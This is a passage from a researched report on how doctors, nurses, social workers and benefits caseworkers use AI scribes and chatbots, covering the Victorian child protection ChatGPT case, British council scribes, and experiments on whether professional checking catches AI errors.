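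Another reason some doctors reject scribes is that writing the note helps them think, so they would lose something even with a perfectly accurate scribe. Benn Gooch, a GP, stopped using his scribe. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) argues that a scribe can take away moments in which clinical thinking happens. One GP in Blease and colleagues' scribe survey made the related complaint that the notes missed "the uncertainty and art of general practice".

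### Products offered directly to clinicians

Companies can reach doctors without going through their employers. Some of the GPs in Derksen and colleagues' survey had started with a free trial, and for others a scribe had appeared in the toolbar of their software. OpenEvidence, an American medical search company, gives clinicians free accounts once it has verified their professional status. Its chatbot answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature, and advertising funds the service.

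The company verifies that its user is a clinician, but a doctor who has just entered her licence number could easily mistake this for her hospital's approval of the product. Claude for Teachers could lead a teacher to make the same mistake.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 American doctors in early 2026. Nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. Some were probably using systems their hospitals had bought, though the Wolters Kluwer survey suggests that others were not.

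British GPs who use generative AI mostly use general chatbots. In January 2026, 67% of them used ChatGPT, 46% used Heidi Health, the most popular AI scribe, and 24% used Microsoft Copilot. The share of users who asked AI to suggest diagnoses barely changed, from 27% in 2025 to 28% in 2026. But the number of users doubled, so the share of all GPs who did this also doubled, from about 7% to 14%.

Locums, who fill in temporarily at other doctors' practices, used AI for different things from partners. Among users, 47% of locums asked it for possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of partners, though the survey included only 66 locums who used AI. Partners were more likely to use it for letters and for notes during the consultation. The reason may be that locums often have no access to the practice's scribe and don't know anyone there well enough to ask about a puzzling rash, but can open ChatGPT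 on their phones. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, some of the riskiest use is by the doctors whom a practice's policy is least likely to reach.

### Nurses and dentists

Researchers have paid much less attention to how nurses choose AI tools, and figures for health staff in general are a poor substitute. TechRadar's *'Patients are ready for this'* reports a Heidi survey in which 90% of NHS staff used AI at work, but Heidi sells AI scribes and has an interest in making their use look normal. Bright and colleagues' figure for the NHS dates from 2023.

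Nurses probably have less choice than GPs over which AI tools they use. A GP partner can buy an AI scribe for the whole practice, while a nurse there would have to ask a partner, and a hospital nurse would have to ask several layers of management. NHS England tells all health and care professionals to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it. This is a real hurdle for a nurse, but in a small practice the partner who wants the scribe may also be the person who approves it. Nurses can open a free chatbot without anyone's approval, so they are likely to have the most discretion when rewording text and looking things up.

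Dentists, many of whom run their own practices, are in a position closer to that of GPs. Research by the Dental Defence Union, which defends its members in legal disputes, found that more than half of British dental professionals used AI in clinical practice and that many worried about inaccurate results and the lack of guidance (*More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns*, November 2026).

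### Where the saved time goes

The British government hopes AI will let GPs see more patients. But GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups said they used the time AI saved them mainly to rest and work less overtime, to avoid burning out. One senior GP said an AI scribe saved "probably a good 60 minutes of my admin time each day".

Saving an hour a day is plausible but probably at the high end. Hassey and Gooch describe an NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, which found that scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation. Most scribe users in Blease and colleagues' survey saw at least 26 patients a day. A GP who sees 26 would save between 52 and 78 minutes at that rate. Derksen and colleagues cite research, mostly American, that measured how long doctors spent on documentation in the record system and found savings of up to 20 minutes a day.

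Lipsky's theory helps explain why the time GPs save with AI scribes does not become appointments. GPs do much of their paperwork after the last patient has left, so a scribe that shortens it lets them go home earlier without opening a gap in the day's list. Someone would have to add patients to the list, and in many practices that decision belongs to the partners, who are tired themselves. Ministers supported AI to increase the number of appointments, but GPs have used it to make their job bearable, and Lipsky's theory treats what frontline workers do as the policy the public actually gets.

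The finding fits less well with his comparison to the Long Island Expressway, which implies that new demand will use up any time saved. GPs have so far kept some of that time for themselves, but they may be able to do so only while nobody else is tracking how much they save. Doctors in the United States have told researchers they fear that employers will expect them to see more patients if scribes reduce their paperwork.

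Patients may still benefit from a doctor who is less exhausted. In the NHS evaluation, the time clinicians spent interacting directly with patients rose by 23.5%, even though appointments became 8.2% shorter. Healthcare Today's *AI is helping doctors* (2026) covers a report in which the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, also found doctors using technology to create more time for patients. These findings are compatible with the focus groups, because a doctor can give each patient more attention without seeing more patients. But the focus groups did not measure how GPs divided the saved time, and Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust's view that there is still "very little understanding" of what it makes possible.

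In its July 2026 letter, NHS England promised national support for AI scribes, starting in hospital outpatient clinics, partly to "help create capacity for additional appointments". Managers usually have more control over a hospital clinic's list than over a GP partner's, so hospital doctors may find it harder to keep the time scribes save them.

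## How caseworkers use AI in records about people

Courts and agencies rely on caseworkers' records to make decisions about people who often never asked for a caseworker and cannot refuse one. A parent under investigation by a child protection department cannot switch to another department. The judge who decides where the child will live has probably never seen the family's home and depends heavily on the caseworker's description of it.

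In the Australian state of Victoria, a caseworker who thinks a child needs a court order writes a protection application report for the Children's Court. The report covers the family's history and strengths, the worker's assessment of the risks to the child and a recommendation. The court may then leave the child with the parents under certain conditions or give the state parental responsibility.

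These records also last for decades. Adults who grew up in care can ask to read their files. A mistake in an early note can spread if later caseworkers rely on it.

### The Victorian child protection case

Around September 2023, a Victorian child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft one of these court reports. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, published a full account a year later in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

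The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child under interim orders and needed the report to decide on longer-term arrangements. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll as one of the family's strengths because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

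The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read it and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT because the language was odd and the risk assessment was weak. The department replaced the report, told the family and, in December, notified OVIC. The errors had not changed any decision about the child, but the parents and the child's carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI.

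The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The worker also claimed to have removed names before typing anything in and to have checked and edited the output. Careful teachers and GPs describe much the same rules.

OVIC concluded that the worker had probably not removed identifying details before using ChatGPT. Names appeared often in the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them how to use it. OVIC also doubted that someone trying to save time would take out every identifying detail and then put it all back. The department could not check directly, because its logs recorded who had visited the ChatGPT website but not what they had typed. The case is a reason to be cautious about interview studies in which professionals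 describe their own checks.

### How far the practice had spread

The worker's colleagues had known for three or four months, possibly longer, that the worker was using ChatGPT, although none admitted to using it themselves. The department reviewed all 796 cases the unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use in court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments.

The true number could be higher or lower than 100. Reviewers looked for signs such as American spelling, sophisticated vocabulary and overly positive descriptions, but people can write that way without ChatGPT, and a careful user could have edited those signs out. The department also had wider concerns about the unit's work, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad document came from ChatGPT or from bad practice. OVIC read nine examples and agreed with the department that none distorted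 the risk to a child as badly as the court report had.

One of the nine described a family home with empty pizza boxes, mildew on the bathroom walls and overflowing "trash cans", which most Australians would call bins. Such details count as evidence about the parents, but a judge reading this could not tell whether the worker had seen the pizza boxes or ChatGPT had added them to a note that the house was untidy.

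Across the whole department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees, almost 13%, visited the ChatGPT website on a work device between July and December 2023. Some may have visited it for reasons unrelated to casework, and the logs would not have included use on personal phones. In April 2024, the department's chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 employees to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten replied, with examples such as translation and writing a macro for Outlook. Employees may have been reluctant to answer candidly because the department had just examined their browsing.

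### Why general policies were not enough

The department argued that it already had controls when the worker wrote the report. It had a policy on acceptable use of technology, online courses on privacy and security, a code of conduct, and training on human rights law. The worker had broken several provisions of the technology policy. In May 2023, the department had also held three sessions for managers that mentioned the risks of generative AI, and it expected the managers to discuss the subject with their teams.

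This defence has some merit, because the duty to protect a family's information still applied when the outsider was a software company. But OVIC had to decide whether the department had taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure, and a worker's breach of a general policy was not enough to answer that question.

OVIC found that the department had not done enough, given how sensitive the information was and how foreseeable the risks were. Staff could not be expected to work out from general materials whether or how they could use ChatGPT. The department had briefed only managers, and it had no specific rules on AI and no technical barrier to using it. OVIC therefore found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles, those on the accuracy and security of information.

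The department issued guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023, some weeks after the worker had used ChatGPT for the report. It told staff not to enter client or case information into public tools and not to use them for child protection queries. But it also told them to do their own risk assessment, weighing a tool's benefits against its risks. OVIC thought this weakened the prohibitions. One caseworker could read the guidance as a ban and another as permission to decide for themselves. Evans and Harris thought extra rules could create discretion in this way.

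OVIC considered the content of the guidance broadly adequate but concluded that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The department could not see what staff typed into the tools or what they did with the results, so it could not tell whether anyone followed the guidance.

### The ban and its expiry

In September 2024, OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for official duties. The department also had to prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly, and scan regularly for similar ones. The blocks had to be in place by 5 November 2024 and remain until 5 November 2026. The order did not cover AI features in ordinary search engines, and network blocks do not stop staff from using a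 chatbot on their own phones.

The department accepted that it had breached the privacy principles and promised to comply. But its secretary called the case an isolated incident and wrote that OVIC had found no staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC pointed out that it had found the opposite, since a court report on a child at risk was very sensitive work.

The duty to block the tools has ended, but neither the department nor OVIC appears to have announced whether the blocks remain. The order set no end date for the department's direction banning staff from using the tools, so the ban still applies unless the department has withdrawn it. If the department has lifted the blocks but kept the ban, it is again relying mainly on a written rule, an approach OVIC considered inadequate in 2024.

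OVIC based the ban partly on the tools' limitations at the time and said it might reconsider if they became better at understanding context. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, and a current one might well recognise what the doll meant, but the department would still not be able to see what its staff were typing into it.

Other public bodies in Victoria have the same difficulty. In 2026, OVIC told a parliamentary committee that, according to a government response from two years earlier, public bodies generally knew about their own AI projects but knew much less about what individual staff did. OVIC had also received reports from organisations whose staff had inappropriately entered personal information into public tools. In its 2024 data, 48% of organisations said they were not using generative AI, though staff at some of them may have been.

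### AI scribes in British social work

Many British councils now supply their social workers with AI scribes, and 85 local authorities used one such product in 2025 (Parker, 2026). *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes a study of these tools by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body where Parker works. The institute published the study in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, between spring and autumn 2025 according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law. Most of the interviews were with social workers who had used the scribes, and the rest were with managers and technical experts.

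The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. They have a great deal of paperwork, and Parker says they spend only about 20% of their week face to face with clients. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, gave examples of the benefits in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

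Some of the saved time also went to clients. One social worker used it to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had been, in addition to the contact the law required. In Tummers's terms, she moved towards her clients.

Social workers could mostly decide how to use the time they saved, but one team leader told the researchers that managers might later claim it through targets or larger caseloads. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said at the same webinar that some areas had already seen the time as a chance to give social workers more cases. This is closer to Lipsky's Long Island Expressway than anything GPs have reported.

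Morgan ruled this out in his own council, where children's social workers had been working an average of nine unpaid hours a week. He reported that a scribe called Magic Notes saved staff in an adult protection team up to nine hours of administration a week during a pilot. This was a manager's account of his own project, and the council had not yet repeated its study of how staff spent their time.

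### False statements and misplaced emphasis

The AI scribes sometimes put false statements into draft records. One draft mentioned a person's suicidal thoughts, which nobody had discussed in the recorded conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before the note went into the council's system. Other drafts misspelt people's names or contained the wrong names.

A draft could also mislead without containing anything false. Some drafts included remarks about the weather or the family's pets that obscured what the social worker needed to record, such as a child's distress at the parents' arguments. One social worker called the way her scribe referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. A worker who checks only for false statements could miss misplaced emphasis, and Parker warns that a slight but persistent gender bias would be even harder to spot.

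Nobody knows how often such errors reach the final record. Councils' evaluations have focused on time saved, partly because councils bought the scribes to deal with a shortage of staff and money. None of the social workers thought errors remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. At least some of those who trust their own checks are therefore probably missing errors.

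### What councils left to social workers

Unlike the Victorian caseworker, these social workers had an approved tool, but they still had to make most of the rules for using it. The table combines Bruff's and Parker's accounts.

| Decision | What social workers did |
|---|---|
| When to use the scribe | Some ran it in internal meetings or dictated notes between visits, while others avoided it with certain families |
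| What to use it for | Some wanted only a transcript, while others also used its summaries |
| How to check a draft | Some read it through in two minutes, while others spent hours or went line by line |
| What to do with the time saved | Some worked fewer hours, while others had more contact with children |

Councils and suppliers agreed that a social worker had to check every draft, but not on what a proper check involved. Some social workers checked so thoroughly that the scribe saved them no time. Workers save more time if they check less carefully, and Lipsky's theory suggests that a social worker with too many cases will tend to do a two-minute check, whatever the council intended. Parker recommends protecting the time saved so that social workers can use it for checking.

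A council would find it easier to write a minimum standard for checking than a rule on whom to record. Some social workers said they would not use an AI scribe with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because it could distress the person. Others worried about children who had bad memories of being recorded in police interviews. These decisions depend on knowing the person, and Lipsky thought managers could not write rules for this kind of judgement.

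Where rules existed, they often differed. Some councils banned AI scribes in statutory work (work the law requires, such as child protection inquiries), while others wanted to use them wherever possible. Some police forces doubted the scribes' accuracy and banned them from meetings between police, social workers and children. Health services had their own rules about which scribes staff could use. A social worker at a joint meeting can comply with every agency's rules by taking notes by hand, but only if she knows about those rules.

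Dumfries and Galloway Council sets rules for how staff use its AI scribe but lets them choose whether to use it. Training was compulsory for 1,100 staff, and about 300 use the scribe regularly. Social workers must edit every note before copying it into the case system. Managers then check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI had written them.

This last check makes sense for a child who may read the file as an adult, but if social workers remove the signs of AI from a note without correcting its facts, a later reader will have less reason to question it. In Victoria, the lawyer became suspicious because the report sounded odd.

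Morgan compares the scribe to a Dictaphone and a typist in one, much as one of the GPs did, and says his council does not ask it to analyse anything. The comparison works less well for a summary than for a transcript, because a typist does not choose which parts of a conversation to leave out. Morgan's staff also use Magic Notes to list the actions agreed in meetings with their supervisors.

Clients cannot see how carefully a social worker checks an AI scribe's summary, but they care whether it is checked. Jed Meers, a legal scholar at the University of York, told the webinar about an experiment in which carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, the social worker used a scribe and checked its summary. The third version mentioned a scribe but no check.

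Ratings dropped sharply on almost every measure when the account didn't mention a check. With a check, the AI scribe was rated better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could provide enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on whether the social worker treated the person as more than a case. Participants knew only that a social worker had checked the summary, not how thoroughly, and they might have felt differently about a two-minute check than about a line-by-line one.

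Supplying a scribe does not end unapproved use either. Parker mentions "shadow use" of general-purpose tools that can also transcribe, which are less likely to undergo the evaluations that some specialist suppliers run with councils. The British Association of Social Workers has warned that social workers are more liable when they use AI on a personal device without permission, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

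### How common unguided use is

Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* provides the most direct figure for England. Of the 155 social workers in a survey the regulator commissioned in spring 2025, 40% had used AI with direction from their employer and 24% had used generative AI without it. The two groups may overlap, so the figures cannot be added. The 24% represents about 37 people, and even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 31%.

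In focus groups for the same research, some participants described cases in which personal information was entered into public chatbots such as ChatGPT, as in the Victorian case. Some employers prohibited AI in face-to-face meetings, while others promoted it for home visits. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* found that many social workers and employers were unsure how they could use AI because England had no national framework. Among social workers who had graduated in the previous five years, 86% had received no specific preparation at university for using AI in practice.

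Respondents were much more confident about AI for paperwork than for judgement. While 83% thought it could reduce administration, only 48% were optimistic that it could support decisions and 46% that it could identify risk and need. Many teachers make a similar distinction between preparing lessons and grading. But the distinction is hard to maintain in casework, because writing up a family's strengths is both paperwork and part of the risk assessment. The Victorian worker described using ChatGPT to tidy up prose, and the result was a false judgement about two parents.

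AI use has probably grown since the survey. *AI in social work*, by Stephenson and Samuel, reports that 21% of 713 social workers in an October 2024 Community Care poll had used AI. The magazine's follow-up a year later, *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*, suggested an increase.

American social workers seem to use AI widely and with little guidance, though the evidence on use and the evidence on guidance come from different surveys. The Moritz Center for Societal Impact at the University of Texas at Austin worked with the National Association of Social Workers to survey 1,179 social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. UT Austin reported that nearly two-thirds used AI in their current job, most often for letters, reports and other documentation. Some also used it for clinical records and in tools for working directly with clients.

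University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) describes a smaller survey of 103 social workers with advanced degrees. The vast majority said their employer had few policies on AI and provided little guidance. Some also found that AI let clinicians see more patients. If both surveys are roughly representative, many American social workers must be using AI with little guidance, but neither survey reports what share of them do.

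These figures may not apply to caseworkers who handle benefits or help people find jobs. Their decisions often depend on detailed eligibility rules, so they may be more likely to ask a chatbot what a rule means than to have it describe a family. The next section covers an experiment with a benefits chatbot that offers evidence on whether staff catch its errors.

Many social workers would welcome clearer rules. Two-thirds of those in the Moritz Center's survey said the profession's most pressing need on AI was ethical guidelines, stronger protections for clients and more training. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes an event where participants debated whether prescriptive guidance would conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own practice. OVIC saw no such conflict. It acknowledged the department's point that its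 worker had broken existing rules, but still found that the department should have given staff clear guidance on ChatGPT.

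## Whether professional checking catches AI errors

Where an employer has no AI policy, the main safeguard against a bad AI draft is the professional who reads it. Teachers, GPs and social workers have told researchers that they check what AI gives them, and European Union law also relies on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But professionals cannot report the errors they missed, so their accounts are weak evidence that checking works. Experiments provide better evidence because the researchers know where the errors are.

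To stop an error, a worker has to look at the output closely enough, notice what is wrong and act on it. Social workers differed widely in how closely they read AI scribe drafts. In the Victorian child protection case, the team manager who approved the court report either did not look closely or did not notice the error about the doll. Small failures at each step also compound. A worker who read 80% of drafts properly, noticed 80% of the errors in them and corrected 90% of those she noticed would stop only about 58% of all errors.

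### Over-reliance, under-reliance and selective adherence

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. The same worker can do both. Telling her to be more sceptical may not help, because she may reject more correct advice along with the wrong. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own search for information.

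Selective adherence means accepting advice that fits one's existing beliefs and ignoring the rest. It is easy to mistake for good judgement because the worker does reject some of the machine's advice.

### The benefits caseworker experiment

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run between May and July 2025 with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, but do not decide the applications. They had four years' experience on average. Many advise on a dozen or more programmes, so they cannot be experts in all of them.

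Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about hypothetical clients. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which elderly and disabled clients can do but other adults cannot. The topics came from mistakes that government eligibility workers make, and at least two experts verified every answer.

Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had selected every suggestion in advance from the output of real models, so they could set the accuracy of each caseworker's "chatbot" at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%. For wrong suggestions, they used the most plausible wrong answers they had.

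Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. Those with suggestions averaged 70%. The gain was 8 percentage points with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate, 24 points at 80–93% accuracy and 27 points at 96–100% accuracy.

Caseworkers got most of the benefit once the chatbot was right about four times in five, and better advice added little. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It occurs because caseworkers reject some correct suggestions. If the chatbot is always right, a caseworker who rejects a quarter of its suggestions cannot score above 75%. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

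Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the questions where caseworkers needed the least help. The table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show caseworkers.

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

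The paper describes the fall on easy questions as about two-thirds, but a drop from 75% to 30% is closer to three-fifths. The exact size is uncertain anyway, because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

We can use these averages to estimate roughly how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. On easy questions, a right suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45, so the chatbot would have to be right more than 81% of the time. On hard questions, it would have to be right only about 17% of the time, because caseworkers answered few of them correctly on their own and wrong suggestions could do little harm. Caseworkers therefore have the most to gain from a chatbot on questions they don't understand, which are also the ones where they are least able to check its answers.

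The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement with it did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. The suggestions did not save them time either. They took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

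The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help, so the experiment tested whether they could spot errors from their own knowledge. At work, a caseworker could open the policy manual and might catch more errors, but she might also be busier. About 37% of the participants failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention, and the researchers kept their answers in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

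Gosciak and colleagues think unused good advice is a much larger problem than wrong advice that people follow. If chatbots are accurate enough, unused good advice does lead to many more wrong answers. But the obvious remedy, having caseworkers defer to the chatbot more often, would make them less likely to catch its errors.

### Officials and algorithmic advice

Earlier experiments suggested that officials were more independent than this. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen recruited 124 Dutch police officers in 2021 and presented them with up to three crimes. For each crime, the officers chose between two places to block the suspects' escape, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. After a cash machine robbery, officers generally expect the suspects to leave by motorway in a fast car, and the system recommended either the place near the motorway or the other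 one.

Officers trusted advice that matched their professional judgement more than advice that contradicted it, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more likely to follow advice they trusted. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference.

Selten and colleagues concluded that officers do not trust AI blindly and may be able to correct some of its mistakes. The experiment cannot show whether they actually do, because neither location was the right answer. An officer who overrules the AI on instinct corrects an error only if that instinct is right. If the AI has learned a bias that officers share, they will probably fail to catch it, as Selten and colleagues warn.

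Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Selten and colleagues discuss, gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this selective adherence when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to such bias.

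The police officers and the benefits caseworkers may have behaved differently because the officers knew the task well and already had a view about where robbers go. That would explain why caseworkers deferred on hard questions, but not why they also deferred on so many easy ones they could have answered correctly. Perhaps they never worked out their own answers because each suggestion appeared with the question.

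### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered each question before they saw the AI's answer. The AI searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cited its sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers.

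Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong.

Answering first may have protected these doctors somewhat, but they were also specialists answering questions in their own field. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several randomised trials, describes a more direct comparison by Everett and colleagues (2026). Doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

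Citations helped the doctors in Chanda's study accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the AI's better-supported mistakes may also have been more plausible. Still, the results are a reason for caution about Gosciak and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots quote policy documents so that caseworkers can verify the answers. A doctor using OpenEvidence, which also gives references, has to read the source closely enough to see whether it supports the answer.

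People may also mistakenly rely on a chatbot to check its own answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with general users, 87% used at least one fact-checking tool. But those who trusted the chatbot most tended to check its answer by asking it more questions, and they used outside sources less.

Professionals trained to evaluate AI output critically can still miss some of its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.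 If the planted errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the gap there averaged about 28 points.

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors avoided its errors only because they didn't use it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the errors' effect without eliminating it.

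Under-reliance also appears among doctors. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 performed well on its own, but doctors with access to it did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a hospital news release on that trial, presents the extra time as a sign of more careful work. That may be right, but a busy GP would have to take the time from other work.

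Pathologists in one experiment were much better at resisting wrong advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), they assessed lung tissue with and without an AI system built for the task. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists could see the tissue image themselves and specialised in interpreting it. A teacher who checks a simplified text against the original is in a similar position, while one who asks a chatbot what a cotton broker was is closer to the position of the benefits caseworkers.

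Most of the chatbots in these trials are old, and current models make fewer mistakes, but a lower error rate does not make the remaining errors easier to notice.

### Checking a draft note

The evidence for checking is better for clinical notes than for diagnoses. Reviewing a note is a different task, because the clinician was usually in the room and knows what happened. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

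Clinicians seem to pay attention to the details that matter. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often corrected names, medication doses and test details. But edits show only the errors clinicians caught. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to remember something that is not on the page.

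*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked with that draft removed the invention, but the least experienced left it in. When the same six doctors wrote the notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, which makes the AI's omissions less alarming.

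Checking can use up much of the time that a draft saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in 2025, doctors who edited AI drafts of discharge summaries finished about a minute sooner than those who started from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For referrals, the doctors who edited AI drafts took longer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which doctors with AI drafts of replies to patients' messages spent more time reading and no less time replying, and sent longer replies.

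### How accurate professionals are without AI

Professional checking improves a decision only if the professional's corrections are right more often than they are wrong. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers in England. Both read 12 anonymised referrals about children and estimated the chances of later events, such as the father's arrest or the child's entry into care. The Cardiff University researchers already knew what had happened.

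The Brier score measures the accuracy of the estimates by adding up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a social worker gives a 70% chance that a father will be arrested. If he is, her score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If he isn't, it is 0.98. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and answering "50–50" to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

The social workers averaged 0.49 and ChatGPT averaged 0.42 (lower is better), but the difference was not statistically significant. The average social worker did somewhat better than chance, because guessing would score worse than 0.5 on the questions with four possible answers. Individual social workers' scores ranged from 0.22 to 1.55, a far wider gap than the one between the two averages. If the best and worst scorers checked the same AI risk assessment, the best might improve it while the worst made it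 less accurate.

The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared and is now several generations behind. The chatbot's scores are therefore a poor guide to how today's chatbots would compare with social workers. The human scores are the more lasting result, but they should also be read with caution. All the referrals came from one local authority, and some questions, such as whether the authority would hold a strategy meeting, tested knowledge of local habits more than understanding of a family. Predicting events from a short referral is also harder than checking a note of a visit the social worker has just made.

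### Overrides as a limited budget

A worker who notices that a recommendation is wrong may still not be free to reject it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited budget. Their example is a homelessness service with a few places in transitional housing. A standing rule, which could be an algorithm's recommendation, gives each place to the neediest household, but the caseworker sometimes sees that another household would benefit more. Scarce places, her managers' oversight and her own limited time restrict how often she can override the rule.

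In this model, her best strategy is to override when the gain today is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. With τ decisions and k overrides left, this threshold is V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1), where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining decisions. It equals what she would lose by going into the next decision with one override fewer.

In an invented example, half of all decisions need no override, a quarter would gain 4 points from one, and a quarter would gain 16, so the average gain is 5. A professional with two decisions and one override left should pass up a gain of 4 but take a gain of 16, because saving the override for the last decision gains 5 on average. If she still has it at the last decision, she should use it even for a gain of 4. With three decisions and one override left, the threshold for using it rises from 5 to 7.75. If she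 has as many overrides as decisions, the threshold is zero.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on how the possible gains are spread out, not on their size. She should save her overrides for the few cases that would gain enormously, if there are any, but use them early and routinely if most gains are similar.

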